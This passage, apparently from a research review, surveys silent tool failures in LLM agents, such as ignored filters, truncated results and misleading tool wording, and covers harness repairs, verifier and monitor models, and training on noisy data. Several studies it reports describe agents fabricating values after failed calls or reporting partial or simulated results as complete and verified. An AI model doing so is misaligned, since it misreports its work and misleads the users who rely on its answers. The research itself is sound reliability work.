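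Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found the same behaviour without Monid when they sent requests directly to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three services ignored a filter when its value contained a typing error, and six of the 14 that could be tested silently returned fewer records per page than requested. Eleven of the 15 services had at least one silent failure.

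FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, recommends that servers ignore search parameters they don't recognise. However, the server must return the parameters it used, and the client must check them. A client can ask for an error instead, but the server doesn't have to comply. If a wrapper leaves out the list of parameters used, the agent loses the standard's main protection against silently ignored filters.

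### Information lost between the database and the agent

Information often disappears in wrappers, the software that turns a web interface into a tool for an agent. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines 15 scientific resources available through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools for AI agents. A language model compared the resources' websites, documentation and interfaces to suggest possible failures, then wrote queries to test each one. The researchers checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

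| Where the failure began | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The web interface (API) | 52 | BiGG Models shows a model's organism on its website, but its API leaves the field empty |
| The wrapper | 25 | The BV-BRC genome database returns quality scores, but the wrapper omits them |
| The database, the agent or an unclear point | 14 | An agent searches ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of "FDAAA 801" and finds nothing |

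Missing data or fields were the most frequent problem, occurring 38 times. Problems with search, filtering or ranking occurred 20 times, and the agent misinterpreted a result only five times. In one case, searches of EMDB, a database of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, could return at most 1,000 rows.

A missing field can matter as much as a missing row. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returned values without units, so the agent had to guess the units. A wrapper could similarly hide the age of Larkfield's balance by dropping a date that the company's system had recorded.

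The test cases targeted suspected problems, so the 91 failures don't show how often scientific tools fail in general. The definition of failure is also broad enough to include functions that a website offers but its API lacks, such as a way of comparing samples, although a missing function doesn't make a returned result wrong.

The split between APIs and wrappers is also approximate. For example, the paper attributes EMDB's row limit to the wrapper in its classification but to the API in its description. The low number of agent errors is weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers ran only one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and designed the queries to isolate failures in the tools.

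### "Searched the FULL text"

Even if every layer passes on the right rows, the text around them can be misleading. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) audited a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. The audit focused on formatters, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model.

One tool searched for a word within a document but read only the first million characters of each field. If it found nothing, the formatter still wrote "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had a transcript longer than a million characters, and seven of those contained words that appeared only after the cutoff. In one document, one such word began at character 1,000,072.

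Another tool fetched at most ten documents and reported "Found 10 document(s)" even when more matched. A search by date, with a limit of 20, reported 20 documents for 1920, although the archive held 4,772. Neither output mentioned its limit, so the agent had little reason to suspect that results were missing.

A draft of one formatter also presented estimated page numbers as exact. The system numbered documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent once cited a document number as a scan number and sent the user to the wrong item.

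### Testing the wording on agents and verifiers

To measure the effect of the wording, Jeffries kept the tool's result the same and changed only its description. The clear version for 1920 described the list as the first 20 of 4,772 documents. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 32 test cases five times with each wording. The table shows the percentage of answers that made an unsupported claim.

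| What the original wording left out | Original wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100 | 8 |
| That the list was incomplete | 62 | 0 |
| That the page number was an estimate | 100 | 20 |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100 | 94 |

Under the grading rules, an agent could say that "the search returned 20", which is true, but not that the archive held 20. This partly explains why the second row starts at 62% instead of 100%.

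The clear wording hardly helped with identifiers. The user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number, so agents should have said that no scan number was available. They usually gave the document number instead, even when it was labelled "doc". A tool that rejected document numbers in place of scan numbers would be more reliable than a label.

Extra facts account for only part of the improvements in the other rows, because some of the clear text also included instructions. For example, the agent was warned not to say that a word was absent from the document, while the original text allowed it to report the word as absent from the transcript. A formatter that gives this kind of permission is especially harmful, which makes the 100% in the first row less surprising.

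Jeffries also tested three verifiers, models that check whether an answer is supported by the tool's output. They judged the same false answers alongside each wording. For the first three kinds of fault, they accepted all 90 with the original wording and rejected all 90 with the clear wording. For identifiers, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

With the original wording, a verifier that accepted "the archive contains 20 documents" was arguably working as intended, since the output appeared to support the claim. A further test varied both the question and the evidence, using 46 false answers that agents had actually written. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

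| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking a stricter question had no effect without better evidence. A company that adds a second model to check its agent's answers may therefore gain little if both models read the same misleading text.

The experiment covers faults chosen from one system, and each agent had to answer from a single tool result. Similar faults exist in other systems. Jeffries wrote a short prompt telling a coding agent to compare each formatter's text with what the code does, and tried it on two popular open-source agent systems. In Hermes, the agent found a search tool that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. In OpenClaw, it found a tool that reported a message as "not found" when the message was only too old for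 the tool to search. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a fix.

### Can simulated tools show these failures?

Li and colleagues argue that a simulator can't reproduce a server silently discarding a filter, because it generates responses from the tool's documentation, and no documentation mentions this behavior. They add that AgentNoiseBench, which injects faults into tool results, has no category for this failure. An agent could therefore do well in a simulated test and still fail with the real service.

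The reasoning applies well to some simulators. *Gecko* (2026) checks the arguments of each call before it generates a response, and its checker caught every syntax error in its tests. A real server might ignore the same mistake and return a believable count, in which case the simulator would give the agent a warning it wouldn't get in practice.

*StableToolBench* (2024) replaced live services with simulated ones, partly because expired interfaces, network faults and failed logins made an earlier benchmark's results hard to reproduce. It stores real responses and gives them as examples to a language model that imitates the services.

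A simulator can also include failures first observed in real services. After testing the 15 research services, Dip and colleagues built a simulated catalogue of 400 records whose server could ignore a filter or make other silent errors. They also tested agents on nine of the real services, giving them documentation with one wrong filter name. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the agents had no extra protection.

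| Model | Simulated catalogue | Real services |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 75.6 |

Silent failures misled the agents in both settings, so a simulator can reproduce the basic problem. But the simulator's results were a poor guide to which model would cope best with the real services. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most wrong answers of the three GPT models on the simulated catalogue but tied for the fewest on the real services. The two tests used different tasks, and the simulated one had a wider mix of faults. The models may also have learned the real services' filter names in training, which would not help with an invented catalogue.

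The advantage of the simulated catalogue is that its correct counts are known and never change. In one test on a live service, a check missed four wrong answers because the total had changed slightly since the agent's request.

Simulation also lets researchers compare failures that a live service wouldn't produce on demand. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company systems and gave it one of eight kinds of unusable result. The model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for refusing in 0% of runs with an explicit error, 8.1% with an empty result, 18.6% with a stale or expired result, and 45.3% with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]". These rates include runs in which the model repeated the unusable text as its answer. The overall rate of 14.1% reflects an equal mix of the eight kinds, so the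 comparison between kinds is more useful.

One way to get both realism and control is to check the simulator against recordings of the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, an office application, using 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. It put the simulator into the same state as the real system before each call and compared the responses. Such a check would reveal that the simulator lacks one of the real service's silent failures only if the recordings contained that failure. To make sure they do, a benchmark designer could first run the three-call comparison on the real service, then confirm that the simulator discards the same filters.

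## Repairs that leave the model unchanged

A company usually can't fix every service its agents call or retrain the agents' models, but it can put software between the services and the models. Some of these repairs prevent particular faults by retrying failed calls, listing allowed values in schemas, truncating results only between rows, or telling the agent how to narrow a query. Others try to catch bad results after a tool returns them, or answers based on those results.

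### A second model that reads each result

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source components that programmers can add to an existing agent. One of them, Silent Error Review, looks for failures reported as successes, such as a response with status code 200 whose text is "Service under maintenance". A language model reads the user's request, the tool's response and, optionally, the tool's description, then judges whether the result fulfilled the request fully, partly or not at all. The agent can use that verdict to try again.

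The test used questions about SQL databases. According to the toolkit's documentation page, *Silent Review*, the component raised the agent's success rate from 6.1% to 10.4% over all questions, and from 6.8% to 12.7% when averaged over groups of questions. The agent also needed fewer rounds (7.9 instead of 8.5 over all questions). But Wright and colleagues don't report how many tokens the reviews used or how often the reviewer rejected a good result.

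The agent still failed on about nine questions in ten. The gain also doesn't show how many silent errors the reviewer caught, since prompting a weak agent to try again might help by itself. The reviewer would probably accept Larkfield Dental's outdated balance of $1,700, because the user asked for a balance and the tool returned one. RITE's State Checker, a similar step, made agents more suspicious but improved their success rate only modestly.

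With the toolkit's JSON Processor, a model writes a short program to extract the answer from a long result instead of reading the result itself. This improved performance by 16% on average across 15 models. If the program runs before the harness shortens the result, it can use everything the database service returned, but rows the service held back will still be missing.

### Checking the final answer

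Kaynar and colleagues tested a "Monitor" on their agents with faulty tools. Once an error appears, a second model reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times per run. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks that at least one of the answer's main figures occurs in a tool result, and recalculates simple totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A model then checks that the answer addresses the original question. If any check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

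| Percentage of runs | No Monitor | Final check by code only | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Wrong or unsupported, all faults | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Wrong or unsupported, partial results | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

The Monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Some of the gain may come from better advice, because the Monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents used.

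It helped least with partial results. The agent that added up half the rows and reported $32,000 would pass the recalculation, because those rows do add up to $32,000. In 224 of the 324 runs meant to return a partial result, the Monitor never acted, since no error had appeared.

False alarms were a serious problem in an early version, which asked a model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The final version still rejected some correct answers, for example when a question asked for a total converted into another unit. The Monitor reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of wrong answers by 6.9 percentage points, but also reduced its rate of correct answers by 5.7 points. Kaynar and colleagues report the Monitor's results only for runs meant to contain a fault, so its false-alarm rate on sound data is unknown.

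### Updating results the agent has already read

A result can also go out of date after the agent reads it, because the old text stays in the conversation. Liu, Fang and Qian built Concord (*When Agent Context Goes Stale*, 2026), which treats every tool result in the conversation as a cached copy. When an agent reads a file, Concord records the file's path, the range of text the agent saw, and a hash, which is a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do. It also indexes which results depend on each file.

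If someone edits the file, Concord uses the index to find those results and checks whether the edit overlaps the text the agent saw. After a small change, it corrects the text directly in the conversation, and after a larger one, it removes the old text and tells the agent to reread the file.

To test this, Liu and colleagues put a false fact in a file, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the true one. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed. The table shows how many they answered correctly when the files did change, and the average number of tokens per question.

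| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 | 13,000 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 13,800 |
| Tool that shows the change, which the agent must use | 36 | 31 | 38 | 22,000 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11,800 |

Alerts worked when agents acted on them. GLM-5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

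The perfect scores come from a small test with local files, in which every edit went through the one command that Concord watches. Liu and colleagues designed Concord to work with databases too, but haven't tested it on one. A database would be harder to track because a new order can change Larkfield's November total without touching any row the agent has read. The software would have to compare each change with the conditions of the original query.

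Concord doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text. It also can't help if the copy was out of date when the agent read it, as with Larkfield's balance in the overnight replica.

### Checking before repeating an action

An error message can mislead an agent that can change records. Suppose an agent charges Larkfield $900 and the request times out. The charge may still have gone through, and a retry would then charge Larkfield another $900.

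*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that checks the system's state and retries an action only if it has not taken effect. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request.

They ran Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, 25 times per task at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The invoice task had little room for improvement because the agent already succeeded 96% of the time.

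The baseline was weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

Someone has to write a check for each kind of action, and the check fails if it reads old data. If the wrapper looked for Larkfield's payment in the overnight replica, it would find nothing and charge again, unless the billing system recognised the key.

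### Making an agent stop

Agents sometimes keep querying a source they have recognised as useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents general-knowledge questions, a search tool and a limit of eight actions. When the search failed, it returned an unrelated paragraph. The agents judged such results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and mostly kept searching on the rest until they reached the limit.

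The researchers then added a rule to the harness that forced the agent to stop searching and answer after it judged five consecutive results useless. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the rule, first when the search always failed, then averaged over six situations, including searches that recovered and one that never failed.

| Model | Search always fails | Average of six situations |
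|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3 / 10.0 | 19.2 / 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 / 14.3 | 26.3 / 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 / 15.3 | 44.8 / 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 / 26.7 | 50.9 / 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 / 38.0 | 50.1 / 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0 / 51.0 | 63.2 / 65.3 |

Claude Sonnet 5 answered only 100 questions, and its average gain could be due to chance. Putting the rule in the prompt worked less well than enforcing it. Telling agents about the eight-action limit worked about as well as the rule for several models, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. But when the researchers doubled the limit, the smaller models roughly doubled their calls to a failing source without answering more questions correctly.

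Asking the agent for its judgments took three to five extra model calls per question. Searching the agent's written reasoning for keywords avoided most of these calls and worked almost as well for three of the four models tested. The rule can also make the agent give up too early. When searches started working again after exactly five failures, the rule lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

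The extra correct answers came largely from the models' memory, which doesn't help with private company data. With such data, an agent that has to stop should report that the source failed or switch to another. Zhang and colleagues tried switching by adding a working backup search and disabling the failing one after five useless results. Average success rose by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, with no clear change for the other two models.

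The tests did not include stale or partial results. The rule depends on the agent recognising that a result is useless, and a balance of $1,700 looks useful even if it is stale or partial.

### Evidence that agents ignored

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between having evidence and acting on it. They examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those 68 runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

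An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

The study also considered which controls would have observed the error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Runs reached (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 |
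| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 41 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

These figures are judgments by a language model, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they can't show how often an independent judge would reject sound work. Few of the errors began with bad data. Forty were wrong decisions and 25 were fabrications, while only one came from the outside environment. A judge can point out evidence that an agent ignored, but an agent with a stale balance may have received no evidence that the balance was out of date.

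### RUBICON: queries that a person can inspect

A company could give an agent less freedom instead of adding checks to it. Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues (2026) argue in *RUBICON* that letting a model choose its own tools and combine the results works poorly on company data. They note that language models answer about 10% of the questions in BEAVER, a benchmark inspired by real company databases, but over 30% when the prompt specifies the right tables and how to join them.

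RUBICON uses a restricted query language. A query for Larkfield's orders might look like this:

```
FIND order_id, amount
FROM Sales.Orders
WHERE Larkfield's orders in November
```

The user names the source and the columns but can write the condition in plain English. A wrapper for each source translates the query and returns a table, which the user can inspect, save or join to another. If a join with the billing system reduced five orders to three, the user could compare the tables from before and after the join and see which orders were missing.

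The main test had seven questions, each requiring two of five sources. RUBICON answered all seven correctly, whether it received plain questions or explicit queries. Given plain questions, a single agent and a team of agents using the same model answered none correctly. Given an explicit plan, the single agent still answered none and the team answered two. On plain questions, RUBICON used an average of 2,440 tokens, compared with 7,609 for the single agent and 34,772 for the team.

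This is thin evidence. RUBICON's developers wrote the questions, and seven correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%. The agents in the team also passed each other prose, while RUBICON joined tables, so the result may show only that prose is hard to join. Agents that write their own SQL and Python can join tables too, as they do in the Data Agent Benchmark.

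In a second test, on a fashion catalogue, RUBICON scored 0.86 for quality, compared with published scores of 0.75 and 0.70 for two specialised systems. It cost less than 2% as much as either. The test used only one source, so it provides little evidence about combining company systems.

Requiring explicit queries reduces flexibility. An employee who doesn't know that invoices are in a separate system can't name that system in a query. Wenz and colleagues accept that users may have to explore the data first, but argue that finding the mistake in an opaque agent's answer can take even longer. They also expect less reliable results if RUBICON has to plan a whole task itself. Explicit queries probably suit a monthly report better than an investigation in which each step depends on the last.

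### What the source has to supply

A wrapper can compare an answer with the results the agent received, and compare those results with each other. To catch other defects, it needs information that only the source or the company can supply.

| Defect | What a wrapper can do alone | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Error message inside a "successful" result | Detect it and retry | Nothing |
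| Figure that appears in no tool result | Reject the answer | Nothing, if the figure needs no calculation |
| Result cut at a known limit | Suspect it and request more | An exact count or a "has more" field |
| Value changed since the agent read it | Read it again before use | A version number or change notice, to avoid constant rereading |
| Copy already out of date when read | Nothing | The date of the last update it contains |
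| Rows that never reached the database | Nothing | A count from the system where they began |
| Two systems that disagree | Detect it, if it queries both and can match the records | The owner, meaning the system of record for that fact |

A wrapper could use the database's own count to fetch rows missing from a truncated result without involving the model, but detecting an order that never reached the database would require the web shop's count.

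A date alone doesn't show whether a value has changed, so warning about every overnight copy would cause many false alarms. If the wrapper also has a record of which system holds the authoritative balance, it can read the current figure there and warn the user only when that read fails.

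## Training agents on imperfect data

Software around a model can retry a call or reject an answer, but the model still has to interpret suspicious results. Reinforcement learning may improve its judgement. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the practice tasks include missing rows and failed calls, the model might learn to deal with them.

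### CoreCraft: practice in a simulated shop

Surge AI uses CoreCraft, its simulated computer-parts retailer, to test and train agents. The simulation has over 2,500 entities of 14 types, such as customers, orders and warranty policies, which agents work with through 23 tools. Mehta and colleagues included noise common in enterprise systems, such as page limits that cut off results without notice.

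Experts wrote a rubric for each task listing what a good answer must get right. An agent passes only if it meets every item. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the February 2026 results, passed 30.8% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 29.7%.

In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. It set the search tool to return at most ten results per call. The tool returned exactly ten orders, the oldest from 18 November, and GPT-5.2 reported them as the full list. Reaching the limit suggested that orders were missing, and so did the dates, since ten orders in the last 13 days of the month suggest about 13 more in the first 17. Mehta and colleagues saw the same mistake in other models.

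They then trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks and kept another 150 for testing. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt couldn't affect another. A language model compared each final answer with the rubric, and the reward was the share of rubric items the answer met.

After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6's pass rate on the test tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.49% and GPT-5.1 scored 36.86%. The model also improved on tests from outside CoreCraft:

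| Test | Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Make one function call | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | Make several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serve a simulated shop customer | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Tool Decathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

On the Tool Decathlon, the model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three of its runs, up from 10.

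These results don't show that the model learned to handle imperfect data. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts before and after training and found that the model did steps in a better order, applied date ranges more consistently and wrote clearer messages. They report no change in how often it fetched further pages. They also didn't train a model on a version of the shop without noise, so the whole gain could come from practising realistic tasks with detailed scoring. The follow-up comparisons they propose, with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or simpler data, might not isolate the effect of the noise either.

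### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

CoreCraft's training method is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward *r* minus the group's average *μ*, divided by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable.

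In an invented example, a rubric has five items, one of which is a complete list of November orders. Fifteen of sixteen attempts stop after the first page and score 0.8, while the other fetches every page and scores 1.0. The average score is 0.8125, with a standard deviation of about 0.048.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that stop after one page | 0.8 | −0.26 |
| 1 that fetches every page | 1.0 | +3.87 |

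Training strongly reinforces the one thorough attempt. It would reinforce it just as strongly if it had scored only 0.81, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between its score and the others.

If no attempt fetches every page, all 16 score 0.8, so none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from the task. This makes rare behaviour hard to teach. A model that fetches every page in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16, but a model that does so in 1% of attempts has only about a 15% chance.

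The advantage also applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces irrelevant choices along with the useful one. If the thorough attempt happened to look up the product's warranty first, training would make that lookup more likely too. These effects should mostly cancel out over many tasks.

### Adding noise to some of the attempts

CoreCraft's noise is a fixed part of the shop. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, instead added noise during training and compared the result with training on clean data. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses a language model to disturb both sides of a task:

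- **The user** may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details.
- **The tools** may fail, return a truncated result, give incorrect or inconsistent information, or add unnecessary details.

The noise makes tasks harder but is meant to leave them solvable. At most half of the attempts at each task are noisy, and NoisyAgent calculates advantages for the clean and noisy attempts separately.

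Grouping clean and noisy attempts separately gives a model more credit for succeeding on the harder, noisy data, as another invented example shows. Suppose a model succeeds in six of eight clean attempts and two of eight noisy ones. If all 16 attempts are in one group, every success has an advantage of +1. If they are in two groups, a success on clean data has an advantage of +0.58 and a success on noisy data has an advantage of +1.73.

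Training starts without noise. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within five percentage points of the rate on clean attempts, the software makes the noise more frequent and more severe.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. Its tool noise consists of failed calls, inconsistent responses and partial results, and this noise also becomes harder to handle as the model improves. The two studies aren't fully independent, because several of NoisyAgent's developers work at Meituan.

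Both studies tested their models with and without added noise on τ²-Bench and on VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel. For the two Qwen models, which Chen and colleagues trained, the scores in the table are averages over six subject areas, and the noisy scores come from AgentNoiseBench. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Clean training: clean / noisy test | Retention | Noisy training: clean / noisy test | Retention |
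|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, both tests | 28.6 / 22.1 | 77 | 29.9 / 25.9 | 86 |
| Qwen3-32B, both tests | 35.9 / 27.5 | 76 | 37.7 / 32.1 | 85 |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6 / 13.3 | 47 | 29.3 / 20.5 | 70 |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 87.1 / 62.2 | 71 | 88.2 / 67.1 | 76 |

Training on noisy data improved scores on noisy tests in every case and did not lower scores on clean ones. Training on clean data raised scores on both kinds of test but did little to increase the share of their clean score that models kept on noisy tests. Qwen3-8B kept 77% both before reinforcement learning and after clean training. LongCat's share on VitaBench fell from 63% to 47%, because clean training nearly tripled its clean score but only doubled its noisy one.

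The Qwen results call for caution for two reasons. First, AgentNoiseBench shares several authors with NoisyAgent and has a similar list of faults, so the noisy test resembles the training. Second, NoisyAgent's main text describes synthetic training tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench as training data. If the models were trained on test tasks, their scores are too high, although the comparison between clean and noisy training would still be fair.

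Neither study reports results for each type of fault, so the improvement could come entirely from better handling of failed calls and confused users, with no progress on truncated or incorrect data. Stale values are not among the faults in either study.

### When noise gets in the way of learning

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method, one at a time, and tested Qwen3-8B on VitaBench's delivery tasks.

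| Training | Clean test (%) | Noisy test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| Half noisy, difficulty fixed | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Full method | 22.25 | 21.50 |

The model learned almost nothing when every attempt contained noise, so training needed some clean attempts. Increasing the difficulty gradually added only 0.75 to 1.5 points, which could be chance.

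Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, also found that noise can interfere with learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips, using tools that search for flights, hotels and so on. During training, any tool call could fail at random with a message that the tool was unavailable. The final test had no such failures.

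Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final success rate was clearly lower.

Even a 10% failure rate matters because these tasks need many calls. The successful example plans that Wu and colleagues used to prepare their models averaged about nine. With nine calls, the chance of at least one failure is 37% at a 5% rate and 61% at a 10% rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that failures stopped the model from completing enough plans to learn from. The wording of the error may also have discouraged retries, although at the 10% rate a second call to the same tool would have worked 90% of the time.

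This is compatible with the NoisyAgent results. Wu and colleagues tested only with working tools, so their model may have got better at handling failures but worse at planning. They also kept the failure rate constant and had no separate group of clean attempts.

### Faults that the model never saw in training

A stricter test is whether training on some faults helps with others. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, created 22 variations of 199 short tasks, in four groups:

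- typing errors and rewordings in the request or the tool descriptions
- extra tools with the same name or a similar function
- misleading names and descriptions of a tool's cost or speed
- a runtime error after the first call, such as a timeout, a refused login or malformed data

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on examples from the first three groups, leaving out runtime errors. The table compares this model with one trained the same way on clean examples. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and some are calculated from the losses the paper reports.

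| Training | Clean tasks | Misleading descriptions | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| GRPO on clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| GRPO on altered examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The model trained on altered examples handled runtime errors better than the one trained on clean examples, although its training data contained none. Part of the difference arose because training on clean examples seems to have made the model slightly worse at handling such errors than it was before.

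Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. After a runtime error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, and in 380 of those cases it gave up without making another call. The model trained on altered examples failed 702 times and gave up in about 240 of those cases. It tried again more often, but it also made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428 for the model trained on clean examples.

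The scoring favours persistence, because a model gets credit only if it makes the correct call after the error, even when the error is a refused login. In a real company, repeating the call then is often pointless, and reporting the refusal would be more useful.

Zhou and colleagues altered every training example without harming the model, whereas noise in every attempt ruined NoisyAgent's training. The type of change may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues altered the text of the request and the tool descriptions before a single short exchange, while NoisyAgent changes tool results in the middle of long tasks, where one bad result can cause errors in every later step.

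AgentRobustBench has no stale, missing or truncated records. Its runtime errors are explicit failures, which most agents already handle better than silent ones.

### Missing values and outliers

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on defects in the data itself. The agents receive a scientific question and a data file, choose a statistical test, run it and report whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

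In one of their examples, the task is to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. A few extreme values in the file create a false relationship. GPT-5.4 noticed them but still used a method sensitive to them, and reported a relationship as a result. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, and correctly found no good evidence of a relationship. GPT-5.4's error resembles those in RITE, where agents that noticed a problem often failed to act on it.

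Only 60 of the 8,642 synthetic tasks in the training data (0.7%) had missing values or outliers added on purpose. For those tasks, the answer key came from a standard way of handling the problem, such as leaving out incomplete rows.

Miao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 425 tasks based on real data. They counted an answer as correct if its conclusion was right and its *p*-value, which measures the strength of the evidence, was nearly right.

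| Test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without added defects | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| With added defects | 12.1% | 23.1% |

The percentages imply that about 91 tasks had added defects, and that the model solved 11 of them before training and 21 afterwards. The 60 defective training tasks may have contributed little to this gain, because the model also became much better at finishing analyses in general. It failed to run one properly on 185 tasks before training and 36 afterwards. Miao and colleagues didn't train a version without the 60 tasks, so the effect of those tasks is unknown. Poor handling of data problems still accounted for 65 of the trained model's 213 failures.

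Their results suggest a way around GRPO's difficulty with rare behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 3,851 worked examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each example followed the same routine, which included looking for missing values and checking that the data suited the test.

| Training | Easier tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Worked examples only | 30.2 | 14.3 |
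| Reinforcement learning only | 44.4 | 25.2 |
| Both | 65.7 | 30.6 |

On the easier tasks, training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning raised the score by 29 points. Reinforcement learning alone raised it by 8, and the worked examples alone lowered it. The examples may have introduced useful habits that reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen. A developer could try the same with pagination, by first training the model on examples of agents that fetch every page and then rewarding it for complete answers.

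### Errors in the answer key

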